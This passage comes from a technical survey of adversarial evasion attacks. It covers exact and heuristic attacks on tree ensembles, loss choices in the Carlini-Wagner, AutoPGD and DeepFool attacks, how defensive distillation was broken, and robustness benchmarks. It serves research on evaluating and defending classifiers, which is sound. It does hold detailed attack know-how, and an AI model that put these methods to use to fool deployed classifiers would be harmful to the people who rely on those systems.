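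Finding that feature quickly is difficult. Each threshold in the model gives a candidate change to a feature, and testing every candidate separately means running the whole ensemble each time. Their solution, symbolic prediction, goes through each tree only once. At every test, it follows each branch that the current input could reach with at most one feature changed. At each leaf, it records which feature has to change, the range it has to move into, and how much the output would change.

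In the four-leaf tree, the search starts at (0.2, 0.3) and records two options. Moving x₁ to between 0.4 and 0.65 raises the output by 1, and moving it to 0.65 or above raises it by 3. The search skips leaf D, which requires both features to change. After visiting all the trees, it sorts the ranges for each feature, adds up the changes where ranges overlap and picks the largest total.

Each step takes O(|f| log |f|) time, where |f| is the size of the model and is proportional to the number of tests. Testing candidates separately takes O(|f| · |T| · log(|f|/|T|)), where |T| is the number of trees. The saving is at most roughly a factor of |T|, although Kantchelian and colleagues call it an exponential improvement. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, the formulas give about 200,000 operations instead of 60 million, ignoring constant factors. The method was fast enough to generate more than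 11 million adversarial examples for training a hardened set of boosted trees.

The greedy search finds the L0 minimum for stumps, because each feature contributes to the score separately, but with deeper trees it can miss combinations of features. Suppose the score is −3, one tree adds 5 only if x₁ and x₂ both change, and three stumps add 1.1 each if x₃, x₄ or x₅ changes. Changing x₁ and x₂ would make the score positive, but changing either one alone has no effect, so the search changes x₃, x₄ and x₅ instead.

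### Faster proofs that no attack exists

Many users of a model only need to know that no adversarial example exists within some distance, and a lower bound on the minimum distance is enough to prove this. Chen and colleagues compute one by treating the ensemble as a graph. Each leaf that the input can reach within that distance is a node, and an edge joins two leaves if their boxes overlap. If every pair in a set of boxes overlaps, all the boxes share a point, which is not true of shapes in general. An attacker can therefore activate a combination of leaves, one per tree, if edges join every pair of them.

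This view also shows that the exact problem is manageable when there are few trees or few features. With d features, K trees and n leaves per tree, the time needed is at most proportional to the smaller of n^K and (2Kn)^d. For two features and 100 trees with 16 leaves each, the second figure is 3,200², or about 10 million. For an MNIST image, which has 784 features, the second figure is too large to be useful.

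For larger problems, Chen and colleagues use a bound that is quick to compute. They add up the highest value each tree can reach within the limit, as if the trees were independent. If the sum is negative, no attack within the limit can make the score positive. To tighten the bound, they merge trees in small groups and keep only the combinations whose boxes overlap.

Suppose a feature can range from 0.4 to 0.6. One tree outputs 2 when the feature is below 0.5 and −3 otherwise, and a second outputs −3 below 0.5 and 2 otherwise. Adding each tree's highest output gives 4, so an attack seems possible. Merging the trees leaves only two possible sums, 2 − 3 and −3 + 2, so the score is always −1.

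Merging all the trees would give the exact answer but could take exponential time, so the user can stop at any stage and keep the bound. A binary search over the limit then finds the largest distance at which the proof succeeds. The table compares these lower bounds with the exact L-infinity minimum from the MILP for ordinary boosted trees, with all features scaled between 0 and 1. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset, and Covtype is a dataset of forest types.

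| Dataset | MILP minimum | Time per input | Lower bound | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.012 s | 0.208 | 0.001 s |
| Covtype | 0.028 | 355 s | 0.022 | 3.4 s |
| MNIST | 0.011 | 367 s | 0.011 | 5.1 s |
| Webspam | 0.00076 | 47 s | 0.0005 | 0.4 s |
| HIGGS | 0.0028 | 68 min | 0.0022 | 1.3 s |

The MILP averages for Covtype, MNIST and HIGGS cover 50 inputs instead of 500 because the solver was slow. The lower bounds are 66 to 100 per cent of the exact values. Letting the predicate variables take fractional values also gives a lower bound, but a much looser one. On MNIST this bound was 0.003 and took 332 seconds to compute, almost as long as solving the problem exactly.

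### Moving one leaf at a time

Zhang and colleagues' Leaf Tuple attack searches for the smallest adversarial change by starting from a misclassified input and moving it closer to the original. At each step, it considers moves that change the active leaf of exactly one tree. It picks the move that shortens the distance most without restoring the correct label, and stops when no such move exists.

In the three-tree example, an attacker might start from (3, 1, 1), where the score is 5. Under L1, her best single change is to return x₁ to 0, which gives (0, 1, 1), at the minimum distance of 2. But if she starts from (3, 0, 0), at a distance of 3, no single change helps, because returning x₁ to 0 restores the correct label and changing x₂ or x₃ increases the distance. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 20 random starting points and keep the best result. They also make random changes to escape from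 points like this one.

To save time, the attack considers only trees whose boxes keep the current input from moving closer to the original. On MNIST, it had about 368 changes to choose from at each step on average, and it stopped after about 159 steps.

Attacks that use only the model's labels work on any classifier, including trees. They also start from an input that the model misclassifies, but they follow the decision boundary towards the original in small steps. The boundary of a tree ensemble consists of flat faces that meet at right angles, so an attack may have to move away from the original before it can reach a closer point, and it can get stuck in a corner. An attack that switches leaves can jump directly to the closer point.

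The table shows average L-infinity distances and times per input for ordinary boosted trees. SignOPT and HSJA use only labels. Cube uses scores and makes random changes to a few features at a time.

| Attack | Fashion-MNIST | Covtype | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignOPT | 0.155 (4.4 s) | 0.047 (0.5 s) | 0.009 (0.5 s) |
| HSJA | 0.065 (1.8 s) | 0.074 (0.2 s) | 0.012 (0.2 s) |
| Cube | 0.038 (5.5 s) | 0.036 (1.0 s) | 0.005 (0.9 s) |
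| Leaf Tuple | 0.028 (0.4 s) | 0.032 (0.04 s) | 0.004 (0.04 s) |
| MILP | 0.013 (15 min) | 0.028 (10 min) | 0.004 (52 min) |

The Leaf Tuple attack was more than 80,000 times faster than the MILP on HIGGS and found adversarial examples at almost the same distance. On Fashion-MNIST, though, its perturbations were more than twice as large as necessary, so testing with it would make the model look more than twice as robust as it is, and testing with SignOPT would make it look twelve times as robust. Leaf Tuple did better on random forests, where its L2 distances were at most 7 per cent above the minimum on eight datasets.

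### Reusing work from earlier attacks

Testing a model means attacking thousands of inputs, and most attacks start from scratch on each one. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) found that adversarial examples for the same ensemble tend to change the same few features. They generated 10,000 adversarial examples each for MNIST and Webspam, and fewer than 10 per cent of the features changed in more than 5 per cent of the examples.

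They therefore attack a few hundred inputs first and select the features that change most often. For each remaining input, they treat all other features as fixed and remove the branches that the input can no longer reach. If a person's age is fixed at 55, for example, the test "age < 50" is always false, so they can remove the branch for younger people. Any adversarial example for the smaller trees also works on the full ensemble, but if the search finds none, one that changes another feature may still exist. A mixed version then searches the full ensemble, so it finds an example whenever the full search would.

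Cascioli and colleagues tested this with the MILP and with Veritas, the search method from *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020). Veritas works on the same kind of graph as Chen and colleagues' method. It adds compatible leaves one by one to push the score as far as possible within a fixed limit, so it solves the budget form of the problem instead of looking for the nearest example.

| | Speed-up, MILP | Speed-up, Veritas |
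|---|---|---|
| Smaller trees only | 2.4 to 25.4 times | 1.6 to 35.9 times |
| Mixed version | 1.0 to 7.2 times | 1.0 to 4.5 times |

Using only the smaller trees missed an average of 6.4 per cent of the adversarial examples that the full search found, and 11.8 per cent at worst. The mixed version lost more of the time that the smaller trees saved with random forests than with boosted trees, because it fell back on the full search in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent. On six of the ten datasets, the full MILP search could not finish 10,000 random-forest attacks in six hours.

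The solver's speed depends heavily on the model. Cascioli and colleagues' full MILP search on boosted trees took 7.7 minutes for 10,000 Covtype inputs, or about 0.05 seconds each, whereas Zhang and colleagues needed ten minutes for a single Covtype input. Cascioli and colleagues had reduced the task to two classes, which leaves only one wrong label to search for, and their ensembles may also have been smaller or shallower.

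### Other exact solvers

People sometimes want to know the smallest change that would have reversed an automated decision about them, such as how much more they would have had to earn to get a loan. Researchers call the answer a counterfactual explanation. Finding it is the same problem as a targeted minimum-distance attack, with added rules about which features a person can change. An approximate answer can be unfair, because someone who follows it may make a much larger change than necessary.

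Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, solve it with constraint programming, which repeatedly rules out values that cannot be part of any solution. They use one variable per feature, giving the number of the interval its value falls in, instead of a chain of yes-or-no variables. In the four-leaf tree, p₁ and p₂ would become a single variable with the values 0, 1 and 2. This loses nothing, because the trees treat all values in an interval the same way. The solver looks up each interval's contribution to the objective in a table, so the objective does not have to be written as a linear formula.

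Khouna and colleagues compared constraint programming with a MILP and with solvers for logical formulas on ten datasets. Constraint programming performed best overall. A method based on maximum satisfiability, which looks for the way to satisfy a set of logical conditions with the smallest total penalty, did particularly well on moderately sized random forests in which each tree casts one whole vote. The MILP remained competitive when features had a moderate number of thresholds and the user could build the program once and reuse it for many inputs.

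Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, still treated the MILP as the strongest attack available to someone who knows the model. They adapted its objective to Twitter spam, where some features cost more to change than others and raising a feature may cost more than lowering it. They did not use the attack in training because producing one adversarial example can take up to an hour.

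### Attacks from outside the model

An attacker without access to the trees cannot use any of these solvers but can still try random changes or follow the decision boundary. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that an attack using only labels succeeded on about 96 per cent of inputs for XGBoost, a random forest and a single decision tree. An earlier attack had reached 32 per cent on a decision tree, although that tree was more accurate before the attack (85 per cent against 77). These success rates are hard to interpret without knowing the size of the changes, because a large enough change can fool any of the models.

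Random noise can also push features across thresholds, so it is a useful baseline for these attacks. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) attacked XGBoost on network traffic from household devices and measured how often noise within the same L-infinity limit changed the label. With a limit of 0.5 on the standardised features, the attack succeeded on 64.7 per cent of inputs and noise on 26.1 per cent. The gap was largest, at 52 percentage points, with a limit of 0.1. At the larger limit, a good part of the attack's success therefore comes from the model's sensitivity to any change of that size, not from the attacker's choice of direction.

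## How much does the loss function matter?

The MILP attack on tree ensembles uses no loss function because it encodes the change of label as a constraint. Most attacks on neural networks replace that constraint with a function that gradient descent can reduce. L-BFGS and FGSM use cross-entropy, and the attack on SVMs uses the raw score. JSMA ranks features by the derivatives of the class outputs, without using a loss.

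By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, so choosing a loss means choosing the weights. Suppose the logits are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, and the first label is correct. The table shows the weights when the attacker raises the cross-entropy for the correct label, lowers the cross-entropy for the second label, or raises the second logit minus the first (the logit margin).

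| Objective | Weights | Weights with logits 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, correct label | −0.34, 0.24, 0.10 | −0.00005, 0.00005, 0.00000 |
| Cross-entropy, second label | −0.66, 0.76, −0.10 | −1.00, 1.00, 0.00 |
| Logit margin | −1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |

Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change any label, but it almost removes the gradient of the first objective.

### Seven objectives

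Carlini and Wagner tested seven functions that an attacker could minimise to reach a target label t. They wanted each to be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs t. In the table, F stands for the probabilities and Z for the logits, "max" means the largest value among the other labels, and (a)⁺ means the larger of a and 0. Softplus, ln(1 + eᵃ), is a smooth version of (a)⁺. The results are for MNIST images with random targets.

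| Objective | Formula | Average L2 distance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | cross-entropy for t, minus 1 | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | (max F − F_t)⁺ | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃ | softplus(max F − F_t) − ln 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | −ln(2F_t) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | (max Z − Z_t)⁺ | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | softplus(max Z − Z_t) − ln 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

The table corrects two printed formulas. Carlini and Wagner give f₁ as 1 minus the cross-entropy, and minimising that would make the target less likely. They give f₅ as −log(2F_t − 2), which is undefined because F_t is never above 1.

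The corrected versions of f₁ and f₅ differ only by a constant, so they should produce the same perturbations, yet the reported average sizes are 4.35 and 3.58. At least one correction therefore doesn't match what Carlini and Wagner ran. The objectives f₁, f₄ and f₅ also don't quite meet their requirement that an objective be zero or negative exactly when the network outputs the target label. For example, if the target label has probability 0.4 and two other labels have 0.3 each, the network outputs the target label, but f₄ is still positive.

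Cross-entropy produced perturbations that were on average 25 per cent larger than those from the logit margin, f₆. The gap ranged from 18 to 34 per cent across the other targets and methods that Carlini and Wagner tried. They call cross-entropy the worst of the seven objectives, but f₂, f₃ and f₄ failed on about half the images. The low average perturbations for those three are misleading because they cover only the successful attacks.

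The distances in this experiment may also be squared. With f₆, they averaged 1.94, 3.47 and 6.03 for the easiest, random and hardest targets. In a later comparison on MNIST, the finished attack, which uses the same objective, averaged 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60. The squares of these are 1.85, 3.10 and 6.76, close to the first set. If the first distances were squared, the perturbations from cross-entropy were only about 12 per cent longer.

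### Gradients that start tiny and then grow

Carlini and Wagner attribute the differences to how the objective's gradient changes on the way to the boundary. They minimise the distance plus c times the objective, and the same c has to balance the two terms throughout the search. If the gradient is tiny at the original image, the attack makes no progress unless c is very large. As the gradient grows, that large c makes the search lower the objective as quickly as possible and ignore the distance.

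With two labels, the size of the gradient depends only on how far the target's logit is below the other label's. The table shows the slope of each objective as this gap closes.

| Objective | 14 behind | 7 behind | On the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 − F_t (f₄) | 0.0000008 | 0.0009 | 0.25 |
| Cross-entropy, correct label | 0.0000008 | 0.0009 | 0.5 |
| Cross-entropy, target label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
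| Logit margin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For f₄, the average c was about a million. Carlini and Wagner also report that the average gradient was 2⁻²⁰ (about one millionth) at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example.

They attribute this gradient to f₁ and say that the explanation also covers cross-entropy. It would cover the correct label's cross-entropy, but the slope of the target label's cross-entropy starts at 1 and falls. The explanation therefore accounts for the failures of f₂, f₃ and f₄, but not for the larger perturbations from f₁. One possible cause of those larger perturbations, as in the L-BFGS example, is that the target label's cross-entropy also falls when a third label becomes less likely.

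### Keeping pixels in range

Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to keep pixels between 0 and 1:

1. **Projection** clips the image after every step. This can disrupt optimisers with momentum, which carry over part of the previous step.
2. **Clipping inside the objective** lets the search variable leave the range but evaluates the network on the clipped image. If a variable reaches 1.3, small changes to it have no effect, so its gradient is zero and it can get stuck.
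3. **A change of variables** writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any w.

For example, a pixel of 0.9 corresponds to w = 1.10. Raising w by 1 raises the pixel only to 0.985. Black and white pixels would need an infinite w, so Carlini and Wagner scale the formula slightly.

With the logit margin and random targets, "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" reports an average L2 distortion of 3.41 for projection, 4.11 for clipping inside the objective and 3.47 for the change of variables. The paper uses the change of variables, although projection did as well.

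### The L2 attack

The finished L2 attack searches for the w that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(max Z(x′) − Z(x′)_t, −κ), where x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1)

With κ = 0, the second term stops falling once the target's logit is the largest, so the attacker gains nothing by raising it further. With a larger κ, the term keeps falling until the target's logit leads the next largest by κ, which helps the example fool other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the data. The share of examples that transferred from one network to the other rose steadily with κ and was close to 100 per cent at κ = 20.

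They found c with a modified binary search. When they compared the seven objectives, they tried 20 values of c per image and took 10,000 steps for each value with Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent gave equally good results but took longer. To avoid poor local minima, the finished attack starts from several random points around the original image, no further away than the closest adversarial example found so far.

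### The L-infinity attack

Replacing the L2 term with the L-infinity distance works badly, because that distance depends only on the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the distance term's gradient acts only on the first. The next step may shrink the first change and enlarge the second, and the search can keep alternating between them without progress.

Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ:

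minimise c · f(x + r) + Σ (|rᵢ| − τ)⁺

The published formula uses rᵢ without the absolute value, which would leave reductions in brightness unpenalised. The threshold starts at 1. Whenever all the changes are below it, the attacker multiplies it by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. She stops when she can no longer get every change below the threshold.

For the linear model with weights (4, 2, −1) and a score of 3.5, the true minimum is 0.5. The threshold falls to 0.9, 0.81 and eventually 0.531, which still lets the score fall by 0.531 × 7 = 3.72, more than the 3.5 needed. The next threshold, 0.478, lets it fall by only 3.35, so the attack stops with a largest change between 0.5 and 0.531.

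### DeepFool

DeepFool uses no loss function and no constant c. The attacker applies the formula for linear models, moves to the boundary that looks nearest, and repeats this until the label changes.

Suppose one label's logit is 2 below the original label's, and the gradient of that gap has length 4. A second label's logit is only 1 below, and the gradient of its gap has length 1. The estimated distances are 2/4 = 0.5 and 1/1 = 1, so the attacker moves towards the first label, although its logit is lower than the second's.

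Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the two-class version of DeepFool as a form of Newton's method for finding where a function is zero. DeepFool usually takes few steps, but each step requires computing a gradient for every class. Sheatsley and colleagues say researchers largely overlook this computation. DeepFool also stops at the first boundary it crosses and does not then shorten the perturbation.

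### Head-to-head results

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with earlier ones on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. For FGSM and its iterative version, which used steps of 1/256, they tried many values of ε and kept the smallest that produced the target label. The success rate is 100 per cent unless the table shows otherwise, and averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Distance | MNIST, easiest target | MNIST, random target | CIFAR-10, easiest target | CIFAR-10, random target |
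|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| DeepFool | L2 | 2.11 | untargeted only | 0.85 | untargeted only |
| Carlini-Wagner | L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.0092 | 0.013 |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.22 | 0.26 (42%) | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) |
| Iterative FGSM | L-infinity | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.0078 | 0.014 |

FGSM failed on more than half of the random MNIST targets even though it could use any ε. It never succeeded for the hardest MNIST target, while the iterative version always did. Both lower cross-entropy along the sign of the gradient, so the improvement came from recomputing the gradient, not from a better loss.

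Carlini and Wagner's attack found closer adversarial examples than the iterative method in all but one of the L-infinity results in their table, by 7 to 16 per cent. The exception was the easiest CIFAR-10 target, where the iterative method needed 0.0078 and theirs 0.0092, although they write that their attacks found closer examples than earlier attacks for every distance and dataset. The iterative method's sign steps have the same length however small the gradient is, which may explain why cross-entropy did nearly as well here as the logit margin.

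Their L2 attack beat DeepFool clearly, but it was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

They also write that they could give ImageNet photographs any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, which changes the value by at most one level out of 255. But their average L-infinity distance for random targets was 0.006, or about 1.5 levels, so the claim cannot be true of every image and target.

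### Defensive distillation as a test case

Defensive distillation showed how badly a poor choice of loss can mislead. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training a network as follows:

1. Train a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, called the temperature, before the softmax.
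2. Record the probabilities that it gives for each training image.
3. Train a second network of the same design to reproduce those probabilities, again dividing by T.
4. Use the second network without dividing by T.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" proposed defensive distillation to smooth the network, so that small changes to the input would have less effect. Attack success fell almost to zero on MNIST and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10, and the gradients shrank by a factor of up to 10³⁰.

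Carlini and Wagner found a different reason for the small gradients. During training, the network has to produce logits about T times larger to compensate for the division by T. In step 4, the logits are no longer divided. With T = 100, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. A logit that was 5 below the largest one is now about 500 below it, so its label has a probability of around 10⁻²¹⁷. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot store a value that small, so the probability and its gradient become zero.

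Vanishing gradients under defensive distillation stopped L-BFGS, FGSM and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities. L-BFGS lowers the cross-entropy for a target label, and in theory the gradient of that loss should not vanish. The code probably computed the probability first, which rounded to zero, and then took its logarithm. L-BFGS worked again when Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by the distillation temperature T or switched to the logit margin. Dividing by T did not make FGSM work, and they could not explain why.

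Their own attacks reached the target label on every image. The table shows how much distillation increased the average distance for random targets.

| Distance | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. This understates its effect on CIFAR-10, where the distances to adversarial examples rose by about 80 per cent, although they remained small. On MNIST, the temperature made no difference to the L2 distance (the correlation was −0.05). In the original tests of distillation on MNIST, however, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 to 100 had cut attack success from 91 to 24 to 0.5 per cent.

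An attacker can also avoid using the distilled network's gradients. Examples made with κ = 40 on an ordinary network always fooled the distilled one.

### Losses that ignore the scale of the logits

Large logits can also arise without distillation. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 defence on which almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. PGD had little effect at first, but became much stronger when they divided the logits by a constant.

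The logit margin also grows with the logits, so they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

−(Z_y − max Z) / (largest Z − third-largest Z)

Here y is the correct label. For logits of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the DLR is −1.0/1.9 = −0.53, and this value stays the same if every logit is 100 times larger. The DLR needs at least three classes.

The table shows the average accuracy of 43 networks, all trained to resist L-infinity attacks, when attacked with each loss. Lower figures mean stronger attacks. AutoPGD halves its step size when progress slows and restarts from the best point so far.

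| Method | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, best fixed step size | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| AutoPGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered the average by 4 to 5 percentage points, while the better step sizes lowered it by 1 to 2. On individual networks, the logit-margin loss was up to 21 points weaker than DLR and never more than 5 points stronger. The choice of loss made little difference under L2.

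AutoAttack combines AutoPGD on cross-entropy, AutoPGD on a targeted version of DLR, a boundary-seeking attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which needs no gradient. Croce and Hein ran it on over 50 published defences, and in all but two cases it found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported. For 13 defences, the accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower.

Cross-entropy also works well if the attacker rescales the logits first. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, divide the logits by the gap between the two largest. Logits of 200, 100 and 10 become 2, 1 and 0.1, which restores the usable weights of −0.34, 0.24 and 0.10. To limit rounding errors, their method also multiplies the logits by a factor that it recalculates at each step. The table shows the accuracy that four CIFAR-10 defences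 kept under 100 steps of PGD with each loss, and under AutoAttack, which takes at least 4,900 steps.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Uncovering limits (largest network) | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
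| MMA training | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.05% | 39.76% |

The first defence is probably the one on which Croce and Hein had found the vanishing gradients. Cross-entropy made that network look almost twice as robust as it was. On most other networks, the losses gave accuracies within about three points of each other, and cross-entropy sometimes beat the logit margin. Against MMA training, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy 7 points further than any of the losses did.

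In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) return to a margin between probabilities, subtracting the correct class's probability from the largest probability among the wrong classes. They report that this loss beats the others on leading defences for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. It is almost the same function as f₂, which failed on more than half of Carlini and Wagner's random targets.

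The rest of the attack probably explains the difference, since how well a loss works depends on the optimiser used with it. Xie and colleagues take sign steps within a fixed budget, so a small gradient does not shorten the step, and there is no constant c to balance.

### What current benchmarks find

Researchers usually compare a new attack with older ones using their own choice of networks, code and number of steps. *AttackBench* ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, with at most 2,000 passes through the network per image. Its optimality score measures how close each attack's perturbations come to the smallest that any of the attacks found for each image.

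For example, suppose the best known distances for two images are 1 and 3, and an attack finds 2 and 3. Averaged over budgets from 0 to 3, accuracy is 67 per cent under the best attacks and 83 per cent under this one. The attack achieves half of the possible reduction from 100 per cent, so it scores 50 per cent.

On CIFAR-10, a version of AutoPGD that tries several target labels had the highest L-infinity score, 97.6 per cent. The basic iterative method from 2016 reached 94.6 per cent in the *Foolbox* library, while FGSM scored 62.9 per cent and DeepFool 46.8 per cent. The best L2 attacks scored 92.9 per cent, and *Foolbox*'s DeepFool scored 40.6 per cent.

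The Carlini-Wagner attack was not among the top five under any distance, but the benchmark's limit on passes put it at a disadvantage by cutting its search short. The paper that introduced the attack had used up to 200,000 steps per image to compare losses.

The implementation of an attack could matter more than the choice of attack. Under the L1 norm on CIFAR-10, AutoPGD scored 90.9 per cent in its original version and about 26 per cent in the ART library. ART restarts the attack five times by default, which used up the allowed passes before the search reached smaller perturbations. Some implementations also crashed, and two attacks ran more slowly than necessary because they computed the gradients of two logits separately instead of the gradient of their difference.

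In another case, the loss may partly explain a difference between two implementations of AutoPGD. On ImageNet under L-infinity, the attack scored 97 per cent in the AdvLib library, which uses DLR by default, and 39.1 per cent in the original code with cross-entropy. The loss is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the two versions performed similarly on CIFAR-10.

Nearly all the top-ranked attacks rescale the gradient so that its size does not determine the step length, and none of them uses a fixed step size. This supports the idea that a good step rule can make up for an awkward loss. Sheatsley and colleagues reached a related conclusion by recombining the parts of known attacks into 576 versions. The parts that worked best depended on the data, the distance, whether the network had been trained to resist attack, and the other parts used.

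In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that weak tests could also undermine certification, because the EU's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems.

In the newest benchmark, *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined minimum-distance attacks into sets instead of looking for a single best attack, and gave each attack only as many passes as it needed. They tested these sets on 13 defences that they had not used to build them. Under L2, a set with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566. Under L-infinity, the sets did so on at most 10. The comparison favours the new sets because the scores cover the whole range of perturbation sizes, whereas AutoAttack was designed for one fixed maximum size.

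RobustBench, the main public ranking of defences, still relies on AutoAttack at a single budget for each distance. When Scionis and colleagues varied the budget, 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places under L2, and all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two under L-infinity.

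## Which model families are easiest to fool under the same distance?

Ordinary tree ensembles were the easiest to fool in the tests that give exact minimum distances. The order of the other families is less certain. RobustBench ranks neural networks only against one another. Comparisons that include other families are rarer and harder to interpret, because each family needs its own attack and some attacks are much stronger than others.

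### What a fair comparison needs

Every model should be tested on the same inputs, with the same distance and the same limits on each feature. The comparison should use only inputs that all the models label correctly, because an input that a model already gets wrong needs no change. The models should also be about equally accurate. Of the six MNIST models that Szegedy and colleagues attacked with L-BFGS, a heavily regularised linear model needed the largest changes, but it also mislabelled 20 per cent of the test images.

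The hardest condition to meet is that the attacks be equally good. Suppose an exact solver finds that a tree ensemble's minimum distance is 0.06. If a gradient attack on a network succeeds at 0.04, the network is certainly easier to fool. If the attack succeeds only at 0.12, either model could be easier to fool, and determining which one requires an exact minimum or a certified lower bound for the network.

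### Seven models on 2s and 6s

Kantchelian and colleagues met most of these conditions. They trained seven models to tell 2s from 6s, using 11,876 MNIST images for training and 1,990 for testing. They tuned the models on the test images because they wanted the most accurate model of each kind and were not trying to compare accuracies. They then picked 100 test images that all seven models labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would make a model mislabel it, measured under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

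| Model | Details | Test error | Distances found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | linear | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | linear | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees, depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Max-of-linear | 30 linear functions per digit | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 units | 0.25% | upper bounds |
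| RBF SVM | γ = 0.04 | 0.25% | upper bounds |

The max-of-linear model computes 30 linear scores for each digit, keeps the largest, and picks the digit whose largest score is higher. The five nonlinear models were practically equal in accuracy, since one test image accounts for 0.05 percentage points.

Kantchelian and colleagues used a MILP solver to find the exact minima for the trees, the linear models and the max-of-linear model. For the neural network and the RBF SVM, they used projected gradient descent under L1, L2 and L-infinity, and under L0 they changed one pixel at a time, trying a grid of values for each.

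The two tree ensembles needed the smallest changes under all four distances. The RBF SVM appeared to be the hardest to fool, and the neural network and the max-of-linear model were about equally hard to fool. Kantchelian and colleagues saw the result as a problem for the theory that adversarial examples come from linearity, because boosted trees are extremely nonlinear.

They published the distances as box plots without a table of averages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, give averages for boosted trees with the same settings, trained on the same digits. The average exact minimum distance was 0.064 under L-infinity, 0.182 under L2 and 0.721 under L1, which is less than the L1 distance needed to turn a single black pixel white.

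For these 100 images, the exact results show that the trees were easier to fool than the linear and max-of-linear models. We can't conclude that the trees were also easier to fool than the network or the SVM, because the attacks on those two models may have missed smaller changes that would also fool them. For the same reason, the network may have been easier to fool than the max-of-linear model it seemed to match.

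A weak attack can hide a large difference in robustness, even between two kinds of tree ensemble. Chen and colleagues compared the exact minimum L-infinity perturbation with the one found by an attack that uses only the model's predicted labels.

| Model, 2s and 6s | Label-only attack | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.168 | 0.064 |
| Random forest | 0.180 | 0.121 |

Fooling the forest took changes almost twice as large as fooling the other model, although the two appeared about equally robust under the label-only attack. However, the forest was less accurate (98.3 per cent against 99.8).

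### Why the sparse linear model was weaker

The logistic regression model with the L1 penalty was easier to fool than the one with the L2 penalty. Kantchelian and colleagues attribute this to the L1 model's few large weights. The effect of such weights depends on the distance used.

Suppose 100 pixels are white in every 6 and black in every 2. A dense model gives each of these pixels a weight of 2 and has a constant of −100. A sparse model gives a weight of 2 to only 10 of them and has a constant of −10. Both models put the boundary halfway between the digits and make no errors. The table shows the smallest change that brings a 6 to the boundary.

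| Distance | Dense model | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 50 | 5 |
| L1 | 50 | 5 |
| L2 | 5 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attacker has to cancel half of the evidence in either model, but the sparse model relies on a tenth as many pixels. It is therefore ten times weaker under L0 and L1 and about three times weaker under L2, but no weaker under L-infinity. Any gap under L-infinity would have another cause, such as a difference in the strength of the two penalties.

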